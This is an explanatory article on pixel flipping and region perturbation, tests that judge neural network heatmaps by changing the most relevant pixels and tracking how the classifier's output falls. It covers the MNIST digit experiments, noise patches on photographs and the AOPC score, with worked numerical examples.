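# Pixel flipping: testing neural network heatmaps by changing pixels, from MNIST digits to photographs

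## Heatmaps and the idea of testing them by changing pixels

Pixel flipping is a test for heatmaps, the coloured overlays researchers use to try to show which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's decision. A heatmap gives every pixel a score. The test changes the pixels with the highest scores first, runs the network again after each change, and tracks how fast the network's output falls. If those pixels mattered, the output should fall quickly. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the test on handwritten digits. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended it to colour photographs. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses it to compare a new heatmap method with an older one.

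### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, and the network passes these values through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get the highest score.

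The last linear layer yields a number $S_c$ for each class $c$. This class score, or logit, has no fixed scale and can be negative. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The softmax turns class scores into probabilities without changing their ranking, but a class's score and probability can behave quite differently when pixels change. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 5, "cat" 3 and "fox" 1. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 87 per cent. If changing some pixels lowers the "cat" score to 0 and leaves the other two alone, the probability of "dog" rises to 98 per cent, although its own score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw scores for this reason. A score can also fall sharply while the probability barely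 changes. With scores of 15, 5 and 3, the "dog" score can drop by a third and its probability will still be 99.2 per cent.

Studies differ in which output they measure. Bach and colleagues plotted both numbers for their digits, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) measures the drop in the logit, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) records the softmax probability. Let $f(x)$ stand for whichever output a study uses on an image $x$.

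### How a heatmap comes about

A heatmap gives each pixel a score, called its relevance. In the convention of Bach and colleagues, positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it, and plots often show the two in red and blue. Each heatmap is for one image and one class, so the same photograph has different heatmaps for "dog" and "cat". Samek and colleagues compared three heatmap methods in 2015.

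Sensitivity maps, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to large image networks, score a pixel by the size of a partial derivative, which measures how strongly the class score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. In a linear model, the derivative is the pixel's weight. A deep network is not linear, so the method approximates it by a linear function near the given image and uses that function's weights, keeping the largest in size across the three colour channels. Using only the size discards the sign, so the map can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Samek and colleagues also pointed out that the derivative shows which changes would make the picture more or less like a car, rather than which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. The derivative can also be zero for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan,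 Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, though the output depends only on $x$.

Deconvolution runs the network's operations backwards, from a chosen activation to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, undo each layer in three steps. Where the network kept only the largest value in a small neighbourhood, they put the signal back where that value had been. They then set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters in transposed form. The result looks like a fragment of the image. Because negative values are removed along the way, a deconvolution heatmap cannot show evidence against a class, and no formula relates its values to the class score.

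Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, begins with the class score, before the softmax, and distributes it downwards layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and all contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, then $i$ receives from $j$

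$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, a total of 6, the inputs receive relevances of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to 3. Repeating this through all layers gives the conservation rule that the relevances of all pixels sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. In practice the sum is only approximate, because biases absorb some relevance, and so does a small constant that keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero.

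Conservation alone does not make a heatmap good. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that divides a linear classifier's output among the pixels according to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign, as if nothing in the image counted against the decision.

Two later methods come up often. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real image, so that the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses derivatives of the class score to weight the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, and produces a coarse heatmap of, for instance, 14 by 14 cells.

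There are now dozens of heatmap methods, and their results differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). They argue that every method makes assumptions, for example about what counts as an absent feature. So a user with two conflicting heatmaps of the same photograph cannot choose between them by looking for a neutral method.

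### Why an outline of the object is no answer key

Several scores test a heatmap by checking whether its relevance falls inside an outline of the object. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues use, a heatmap gets a hit if its highest point lies on the object. Another score measures the share of relevance inside the outline. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports both scores alongside pixel flipping. But relevance outside the outline can mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network uses the background.

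Networks can classify images well using the background. Hard ImageNet is a collection of photographs in which objects are strongly correlated with their surroundings. On its original test set, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) found that classifiers that saw only the background scored very high, and that using the object and background together worked best. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients marks pixels on the leaf too. This may be sensible, since a leaf is a reasonable clue to a butterfly.

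*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) gives a harder case. A network classified a photograph as "castle", and LRP marked both the castle and a gas lamppost. If the heatmap were scored against an outline of the castle, the lamppost would count as a mistake. Bykov and colleagues computed many heatmaps, each from a randomly varied version of the network's weights. The castle kept its positive relevance even in the cautious heatmaps, while the lamppost's relevance changed sign from one version to the next. This suggests that the lamppost was at most an unreliable clue, which the outline could not have shown.

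Blank areas of an image can also contain evidence. A handwritten 4 differs from a 9 by its open top, and a 3 differs from an 8 by the strokes missing on its left. Bach and colleagues found strong positive relevance on the blank area at the top of a 4, and their digit experiment confirmed that such blank pixels matter to the classification. Samek and colleagues point out that a heatmap covering exactly the pixels of a 3 would match its outline perfectly, but those pixels do not suffice to tell the 3 from an 8 or a 9.

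Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that such comparisons don't distinguish: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that human labels can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation should also work for wrong predictions, and an outline of the correct object does little to explain why the network chose something else. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, likewise consider it generally impossible to collect true explanations as a reference. That leaves indirect evidence, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models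 with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions.

Outlines are still of some use in judging heatmaps. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the object in their example photographs with a grey square, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply. Simonyan and colleagues entered their sensitivity maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects and reached an error of 46.4 per cent, against the winner's 29.9, although their network was trained without outlines. A heatmap with nearly all its relevance away from the object therefore deserves some suspicion. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on the network, and checking requires running it on changed images.

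### The test, step by step

The grey square already contains half of the idea. Zeiler and Fergus slid it across the picture and mapped the class probability for each position, so the covering itself produced the map. In pixel flipping the heatmap comes first, from any method at all, and determines which pixels to change. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, and erasing those parts as a stress test of the claim. The procedure is short:

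1. Record the network's output for the untouched image, and compute the heatmap for the class in question.
2. Rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, by relevance.
3. Write a replacement into the next group in the ranking. Earlier changes stay in place.
4. Run the network on the changed image and record its output for the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a chosen number of changes.
6. Plot the output against the number of changes, average over many images, and summarise the curve in one number.

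Samek and colleagues write $x^{(0)} = x$ and $x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$, where $r_k$ is the $k$-th location in the ranking and $g$ removes the information at that location. The values $f(x^{(0)}), f(x^{(1)}), \dots$ form the perturbation curve.

A toy classifier with four pixels shows what the curve can and cannot detect. Suppose the classifier computes $f = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 3x_4$, every pixel has the value 1, and replacing a pixel sets it to 0. The correct relevances are then 4, 2, 1 and −3. A faulty heatmap swaps the first and third values.

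| Order of change | Start | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct heatmap, highest relevance first | 4 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Faulty heatmap, highest relevance first | 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Correct heatmap, largest absolute value first | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct heatmap, lowest relevance first | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Flipping pixels in the order given by the correct heatmap lowers the output sooner than using the faulty one. All four curves start and end at the same values, so they differ only in between. The curve depends only on the ranking of the relevances, so values of 400, 20, 1 and −0.1 would give exactly the same curve as the correct ones. The test therefore cannot check a property like LRP's conservation rule.

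In the toy example, unlike in a real network, each pixel has the same effect no matter when it is changed. If either of two headlights were enough for a network to classify an image as "car", removing the first would have almost no effect and removing the second would have a large one. A single score per headlight could not express that. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of the parts as an assumption behind erasure tests, though they do not necessarily endorse it.

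Changing enough pixels in any photograph will usually lower the network's output, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence that a heatmap is good. The usual comparison is a random ordering of the same pixels, and a useful heatmap has to make the output fall faster than that.

The experimenter has to make several choices. Pixels can be changed most relevant first (MoRF), where a good heatmap makes the output fall quickly, or least relevant first (LeRF), where the output should stay high for a long time. The experimenter also decides how many pixels to change, whether to change them singly or in patches, and what to replace them with: an inverted value, a constant colour, noise, a blur or invented content that fits the surroundings. Another choice is how to summarise the resulting curve. Samek and colleagues proposed the average drop in output, known as AOPC.

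Two papers from 2026 use very different settings. *MambaLIFT* ranks pixels by absolute relevance, changes them in both descending and ascending order, fills them with a mean colour and scores a heatmap by the difference between the areas under the two curves. It repeats the test with a blur because results depend on the replacement. In its deletion test, *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the least relevant pixels first, up to 90 per cent of the image, and takes the area under a single curve of softmax probabilities, using only correctly classified images. The scores from the two papers are not comparable, although both papers call the result faithfulness.

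## Inverting the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues ran the first pixel-flipping experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to the collection's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the original scans were pure black and white. The makers resized each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which left some greys along the edges of the strokes, and then placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 field. Nearly all of the 784 pixels are therefore either ink or blank paper, which makes it easy to choose a replacement for a pixel, since the natural change is to turn one into the other.

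### The network and its heatmaps

Bach and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so flipping a pixel means multiplying its value by −1. They chose this scale to encourage the network to find evidence in white pixels as well as black ones. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they had normalised the digits differently, and they reported that only black pixels gave the network a strong input.

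The network has three hidden layers, each with 1,296 rectified units, which set negative results to zero. After a million training steps, it classified 99.2 per cent of digits correctly. During training, Bach and colleagues shifted the digits by up to 4 pixels in each direction and added 10 per cent salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white. They wanted the network to rely on a digit's shape rather than its position.

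The experiment used LRP heatmaps computed without the method's small stabilising constant, because the constant absorbs some of the relevance. This loss is a problem particularly in heatmaps for a class other than the digit's own, which part of the experiment needed.

### Why inversion suits a linear score

Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and every $x_i$ is −1 or 1. The relevance of pixel $i$ is its contribution, $R_i = w_i x_i$. Flipping the pixel turns this contribution into $-w_i x_i$, so the score changes by $-2R_i$. The effects of several flips add up. If $S$ is the set of flipped pixels, the new score is

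$$f(x_S) = f(x) - 2\sum_{i \in S} R_i$$

Flipping the $k$ pixels with the highest relevance gives the lowest possible score for $k$ flips. Flipping in order of relevance therefore produces a curve that lies at or below the curve of any other order at every step. A constant bias term makes no difference. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues divide it equally among the pixels, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

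Three pixels with weights $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and values $x = (1, -1, 1)$ (black, white and black) have relevances 0.5, 1 and 2, which sum to the score of 3.5.

| Order of flipping | Start | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance first (pixels 3, 2, 1) | 3.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Lowest relevance first (pixels 1, 2, 3) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Average over all orders | 3.5 | 1.17 | −1.17 | −3.5 |

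Averaging the curves from many random orderings approximates the average over all orders. For a linear score without a bias, the average over all orders is always a straight line from $f$ to $-f$, because each random flip changes the score by the same amount on average.

Pixel 2 works like the blank top of a 4. Its weight is negative, so ink there would count against the class. The pixel is white, so it contributes +1. Flipping it adds ink and lowers the score by 2.

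This works only because white is −1. If white were 0 and black 1, the same classifier would read $f = u_1 - 2u_2 + 4u_3 - 1.5$, where $u_i$ is the pixel's value on the new scale. For the same image, with $u = (1, 0, 1)$, the score is still 3.5, but the contributions of the pixels are now 1, 0 and 4. The heatmap now ranks the white pixel last, below pixel 1, although inverting the white pixel still lowers the score by 2 and inverting pixel 1 lowers it by only 1. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, warn more generally that a heatmap method that multiplies by the pixel's value can give an important pixel a score of zero just because its value is zero.

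The formula $-2R_i$ also holds for grey pixels, but inversion barely changes them. A pixel with the value 0.1 becomes −0.1, which is nearly the same grey, and a pixel at 0 does not change. In a picture full of mid-greys, most flips would remove almost nothing.

### How far the argument carries over to a network

A network of rectified units is closer to the linear case than it may seem. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that when all the units are rectified, the LRP rule without the constant gives each pixel its own value times the partial derivative of the class score:

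$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) briefly derives the same result for linear layers and recommends computing the relevances this way because there is no fraction to stabilise. On the digits, $x_i$ is nearly always −1 or 1, so the relevance is about as large as the derivative, and LRP differs from a sensitivity map mainly in keeping a sign.

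As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, such a network is exactly linear, and each flip changes the score by $-2R_i$. But a flip takes a pixel across its whole range, so units will switch. For example, the single unit $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 when both pixels are 1, and each pixel has relevance 1. The linear formula predicts −1 after one flip and −3 after two, but the output drops to 0 after the first flip and stays there. The relevances were correct only for the original image, and Bach and colleagues sorted the pixels only once, before the flipping began.

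A better way of scoring single pixels would not remove the difficulty, for the same reason as with the two headlights. Ancona and colleagues examined five heatmap methods and asked when the scores of any group of pixels add up to the change in output from removing that group. They proved that this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

Ancona and colleagues give an example from MNIST, using a network with a different type of unit and an image of a zero. They made one heatmap by replacing one pixel at a time and noting the change in output, and another with integrated gradients, which gave high relevance to the blank middle of the zero. They then removed pixels in the order given by each heatmap. Following the one-at-a-time heatmap changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, but after that integrated gradients did better. They suggest that a single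 blank pixel in the middle hardly matters, while many of them together do. So which heatmap does better can depend on how many pixels the experimenter changes, even on a digit.

Nonlinearity also means that the relevance order is not guaranteed to be the most damaging one. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) argues that the test should ideally have two references, a random order as the lower one and the most damaging order, found by brute-force search, as the upper one. For a linear score, the relevance order is already the upper reference. For a real network, finding the upper reference would require a search, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose just 8 of 784 pixels. Bach and colleagues had no upper reference, so their curves can show that one order is better than another, but not how close it comes to the best.

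### Five orders of flipping

Bach and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over the threes and fours in the test set, about a thousand of each. They first inverted only background pixels, starting with the most relevant. The output for the correct class fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. This agrees with the heatmaps, which showed positive relevance in the blank area on the left of a 3.

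They then flipped the pixels with the highest relevance, whether on or off the strokes, and the output for the correct class again fell sharply. It fell very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero.

Comparing these two orders gives better evidence than either curve alone. Both orders flip the same number of pixels, so the sharp fall can't simply be the network's reaction to a damaged image. Grey pixels weaken the comparison slightly, because their values are near zero, so they tend to have relevance near zero and flipping them changes little, but there are few of them.

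To check that the result did not depend on the threes and fours, Bach and colleagues repeated the test on all ten digits, comparing the output for the correct class with the highest output among the wrong classes. When they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, the output for the correct class fell quickly until another class overtook it. When they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero, it fell much more slowly. They also plotted the results of flipping pixels in random order next to the near-zero results, but did not discuss them.

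A random order is a fairly weak baseline on MNIST. The digit fits in a box of 400 pixels, so the other 384 of the 784 pixels are blank margin, and about half of all random flips land there. A crude heatmap that marked only the whole middle of the image would probably beat a random order. Beating it shows that a heatmap has found roughly the right area, but is much weaker evidence that the heatmap ranks the pixels within that area correctly.

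For the last order, Bach and colleagues computed the heatmap for a wrong class, 8 for the threes and 9 for the fours, and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance first. In the linear case, flipping a pixel with relevance −1 raises that class's score by 2, so these flips should push the digit towards the wrong class. The output for the correct class declined sharply in both cases. Over an intermediate range of flips, the network classified the threes as eights. The fours turned into what Bach and colleagues describe as a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the output for 9 rose only moderately.

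This is a harder test than making the output fall, because many kinds of damage would lower the network's output for "3" but far fewer would raise its output for "8". The mixed result suggests that the negative relevances point to what is missing, but that flipping pixels one by one down a list doesn't always form a proper stroke.

### Single digits, flipped until the label changes

The averaged curves don't show what happens to the image, so Bach and colleagues also printed a few digits at successive stages. They flipped 1 per cent of the pixels (about 8) at a time and stopped when the network's predicted class changed.

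In one set of examples, Bach and colleagues used the heatmap for the predicted class and flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first. This removes evidence for the predicted class without targeting any other. Different examples of a 7 ended up in different classes, as did different examples of an 8. They conclude that which other class a digit is closest to depends on how the person wrote it.

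In the other set, Bach and colleagues picked a wrong class at random, computed the heatmap for that class and flipped the pixels with the lowest relevance first. A 4 became rounded at its lower left end. A 7 being turned into a 1 had a spot of negative relevance just above its vertical stroke, which they interpreted as a sign that the stroke was too short for a 1. They found the finished digits plausible to a human eye.

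It matters that the altered digits look plausible, because a fast fall in the score could have a less favourable explanation. On this network, LRP amounts to pixel value times derivative, so the test flips the pixels for which the derivative predicts the largest drop. This could in principle exploit quirks of the network and produce an image that a person still reads as a 3 but the network no longer classifies as one. A 7 that turns into a recognisable 1 suggests that the score fell for a different reason. However, these are only a handful of printed examples, and one of them, the blob on a stick, is less convincing.

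### Adding ink, and noise in training

Flipping a pixel removes ink if the pixel is part of a stroke and adds ink if it is blank. Whether flipping adds or removes ink depends on where the relevance is high, and the threes could not have become eights without added ink.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on a heatmap method called DeepLIFT, describes a later MNIST experiment that tried to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6 by only erasing pixels. For each pixel, the experimenters subtracted its score for the target class from its score for "8". They erased up to 157 pixels, or 20 per cent of the image, starting with the largest differences, and measured how far the balance between the two classes had shifted. This works because a 3 and a 6 are both roughly an 8 with something missing, but erasing could not turn a 3 or a 6 into an 8. Inversion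 can test the relevance a heatmap gives to blank areas, but erasing cannot, because erasing a blank pixel changes nothing.

Inversion leaves black specks on the background and white holes in the strokes. Many networks would not have been trained on such images, and their output might fall for that reason alone. This was probably less of a problem here because the training images contained salt-and-pepper noise. The noise affected ten per cent of the 784 pixels, or about 78 per image, far more than the first few steps of flipping change. This is an inference, since Bach and colleagues did not give it as a reason for the noise and did not repeat the test on a network trained without it. It is consistent with their finding that the network tolerated a good deal of flipping when the pixels with relevance near zero were flipped first.

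Brocki and Chung provide some support from photographs. They trained networks on images with random pixels and small squares set to zero, then ran the removal test by setting pixels to zero. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the output of these networks fell more slowly than that of ordinarily trained networks, which suggests that the damage itself causes part of the usual fall. When they started with the pixels of most negative relevance, the output of the specially trained networks first rose, as it should when evidence against a class disappears, while that of the ordinary networks dropped at once. If the same holds for digits, the rise in the output for "8" may have depended partly on the noise in training.

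Flipping only partly resembles salt-and-pepper noise. The noise is scattered evenly, while pixels flipped in order of relevance cluster in a few places, such as the gap on the left of a 3. Training with noise would not have prepared the network for a dense patch of wrong pixels.

### What the digits could not settle

Bach and colleagues called their analysis "semi-quantitative". They presented curves and described them as fast or slow, without reducing them to a single number. They also admitted a mild bias towards their own method. Digits are defined by their geometry, which a network can learn well, and Bach and colleagues expected a well-trained network to produce more informative heatmaps. People and networks are also more likely to rely on the same features in digits than in complicated natural scenes.

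The digit experiment is also limited because it flipped pixels according to only one heatmap method, LRP. Bach and colleagues compared different orders taken from LRP heatmaps with each other and with a random order, although they wrote that pixel flipping can distinguish between two methods whose heatmaps look equally good to a person. The results show that LRP's relevances carry information about this network, but not that LRP is better than any other method. Bach and colleagues described the test as a starting point.

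They also saw that inversion would not work as easily on photographs, and suggested that each category might need its own kind of mask. A mask removes information only if it differs from the pixels it replaces. They noted that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Later papers use the name "pixel-flipping" for tests that don't necessarily invert pixels. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets patches of 4 by 4 pixels to black in its test on MNIST. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), flipping a pixel means replacing it with a placeholder value, which need not be its opposite.

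## From single pixels to patches of noise on photographs

Inversion is less suited to colour photographs, where each pixel has three values between 0 and 255 and can therefore be any of 16.8 million colours. Each pixel is also a much smaller part of the image, 1 of 51,529 in a 227 by 227 photograph compared with 1 of 784 in a digit. Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to photographs in September 2015, two months after the digit experiment, and called the new method region perturbation. Their journal version, published in November 2017, adds an appendix.

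### Removing any region in any way

Samek and colleagues treat a heatmap as an ordered list of $L$ locations, $\mathcal{O} = (r_1, \dots, r_L)$, from the highest relevance downwards. A location can be a single pixel or a patch. Changing the locations in this MoRF order produces a series of images:

$$x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{MoRF}},\, r_k\big) \quad \text{for } 1 \le k \le L$$

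Here $x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}$ is the image after $k$ changes, and $g$ can remove the information at location $r_k$ in any way, for example by randomising or blurring the pixels there. The digit experiment is the special case where each location is one pixel and $g$ multiplies its value by −1.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses the network's outputs on these images into one number:

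$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

The difference inside the sum is the drop in the output $f$ after $k$ changes. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the data set, whose distribution is $p(x)$. The divisor is $L + 1$ because the sum starts at $k = 0$, where the drop is always zero. A large AOPC means the output fell early and stayed low.

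The earlier toy classifier, $f = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 3x_4$, starts with every pixel at 1 and an output of 4. Removing a pixel sets it to 0.

| Order of removal | Drop after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 removals | AOPC for $L = 2$ | AOPC for $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct relevances (4, 2, 1, −3) | 0, 4, 6, 7, 4 | 3.33 | 4.2 |
| Faulty relevances (1, 2, 4, −3) | 0, 1, 3, 7, 4 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| Correct sizes without signs (4, 2, 1, 3) | 0, 4, 1, 3, 4 | 1.67 | 2.4 |
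| Average over all orders | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For the correct relevances and $L = 4$, the drops add up to 21, and 21 divided by 5 is 4.2. If the same method scored 2.2 on a second image, its AOPC over the two images would be 3.2.

The heatmap without signs gives every pixel the right magnitude, but it ranks the pixel that counts against the class second, and removing that pixel pushes the output back up. Over all four removals, it scores only a little better than a random order. The choice of $L$ can also change a ranking. In the table, the heatmap without signs beats the faulty one after two removals but loses to it after four. Samek and colleagues stop well before the whole image is gone because they care only about the most relevant regions.

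### The case for random colours

Samek and colleagues chose a $g$ that replaces every pixel in a patch with noise drawn from a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. They consider a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the output. Removing information in a more specialised way, such as painting in a plausible background, would test something narrower.

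Samek and colleagues give three further reasons for using uniform noise. A realistic fill requires a model of what image patches look like, and the assumptions in that model could bias the result, while uniform noise needs no model. Noise also treats all regions alike and can produce any possible image. Finally, they wanted to see how the network behaves off the data manifold, meaning on images unlike real photographs, and noise produces such images.

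The claim of equal treatment is only roughly right. Noise has the same distribution everywhere, but it changes some colours more than others. On a scale from 0 to 255, a uniformly random value differs from black or white by 127.5 on average, and from middle grey by only about 64. Noise therefore changes a grey road less than a snowfield. Noise is still a clear improvement on inversion or a grey box, which would both leave the road almost unchanged.

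Three months later, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), a group that included some of the same researchers, warned in *Analyzing Classifiers* that random colours can create strong edges, which may affect classes that a classifier recognises by their sharp outlines. A blurred patch can resemble sky, water or cloth and so add evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person. The group was testing an older type of classifier, the Fisher vector, which summarises tens of thousands of small local descriptions of an image. They replaced these descriptions with others drawn from a statistical model, so that the altered data stayed close to real data. Samek and colleagues had wanted to avoid this kind of model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) also avoids noise, filling removed pixels from their surroundings to limit uncontrolled behaviour of the network on unrealistic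 images.

### Three sets of 5,040 photographs

Samek and colleagues used two existing networks unchanged. The Caffe reference model was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted mostly by object, and the other network was trained to recognise scenes on 2,448,873 photographs from the MIT Places collection, in 205 categories. Both have the same design, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. MIT CSAIL's definition file for a Places network of this type specifies an input of 227 by 227 pixels and first-layer filters 11 pixels wide.

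They tested the Caffe model on the first 5,040 images of the 2012 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC2012). They tested the Places network on 5,040 images from its own test set and another 5,040 from SUN397, a separate collection of scenes, using only images from categories the network was trained to recognize.

Each heatmap was for the class that the network predicted, right or wrong, so the test needed no labels. Wrong predictions must have been common, since OpenVINO's *caffenet* page gives the Caffe model an accuracy of only 56.7 per cent. Using the predicted class makes sense if the aim is to explain what the network did, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the choice between the predicted and the true class among the design decisions that such tests are sensitive to.

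The patches measured 9 by 9 pixels and did not overlap. Each covered 0.157 per cent of the image, close to the 0.128 per cent that one pixel covers in a digit. A side of 227 pixels fits 25 whole patches, so there were about 625 to rank. Samek and colleagues replaced the first 100, or 15.7 per cent of the image. They chose the patch size because it let them change a significant part of the image in 100 steps, the most they had the computing power for, and because it roughly matches the size of the networks' filters. Their formula ranks each location by a single score, but they do not specify how they combined the relevances of a patch's 81 pixels into one.

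Because the noise is random, Samek and colleagues repeated everything ten times, so testing one ordering on one set of images takes about 5 million runs of the network. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. The team chose 5,040 images as a compromise between computing time and a representative sample.

| | Digits (Bach and colleagues) | Photographs (Samek and colleagues) |
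|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28 pixels | 227 × 227 pixels |
| Pixel values | One value, nearly always −1 or 1 | Three colour values, anywhere on the scale |
| Operation | Multiply the value by −1 | Overwrite with uniform noise, ten repeats |
| Unit changed | One pixel (0.128% of the image) | One 9 × 9 patch (0.157% of the image) |
| Share changed | Growing shares; in the printed examples, 1% at a time until the predicted class changes | 15.7% in 100 steps |
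| Heatmap methods | LRP | LRP, deconvolution, sensitivity maps |
| Summary | Curves, without a single score | AOPC, relative to a random ordering |

### The settings of the heatmap methods

For sensitivity maps and deconvolution, Samek and colleagues combined the numbers for a pixel's three colours by taking either the largest absolute value or the square root of the sum of squares. Both methods discard the sign. LRP relevances can simply be added across the colours.

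They ran LRP in three settings, which they took from Bach and colleagues without tuning. Two of them use the rule that divides a unit's relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions, with a stabilising constant $\epsilon$ of 0.01 or 100 added to the size of the denominator. The third setting distributes relevance separately over the positive contributions $z^+_{ij}$ and the negative contributions $z^-_{ij}$:

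$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^+_{i'j}} + \beta\, \frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^-_{i'j}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha = 2,\ \beta = -1$$

In the earlier example, a unit with relevance 3 had inputs that contributed 4, 3 and −1. The two positive inputs share 6, twice the unit's relevance, and receive 3.43 and 2.57. The negative input receives −3, so the total is still 3. With $\epsilon = 100$, the same inputs would receive 0.113, 0.085 and −0.028, which add up to only 0.17, so nearly all of the relevance is lost. The loss is greatest at units whose contributions almost cancel, so a large $\epsilon$ suppresses those units compared with the rest.

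### LRP first, sensitivity maps last

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three sets of images. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random ordering, and sensitivity maps came last. Samek and colleagues plot the AOPC relative to the random ordering for each number of steps. They also repeated the comparison with the networks in training mode, in which some units switch off at random, and got qualitatively the same result.

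On SUN397, changing the patches that the sensitivity maps marked as most important lowered the network's output less than changing patches chosen at random. On the MIT Places images, with the same network, the sensitivity maps did better than the random ordering, at least for the first steps.

Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places photographs, so the SUN397 photographs are out-of-distribution. Training has done little to shape how the network responds to small changes in such images, and a derivative measures only that response. LRP and deconvolution depend less on it. This explanation fits the pattern, but Samek and colleagues did not measure how much the two data sets differ or test it on other pairs of data sets.

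They also give a more general reason for the weakness of sensitivity maps. In their example photograph of scooters, the sensitivity map marks the empty street, because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the score for "scooter". But the street contains little evidence for a scooter, so covering it with noise destroys little. Exploiting the derivative also requires changing the pixels in a particular direction, which random colours rarely do.

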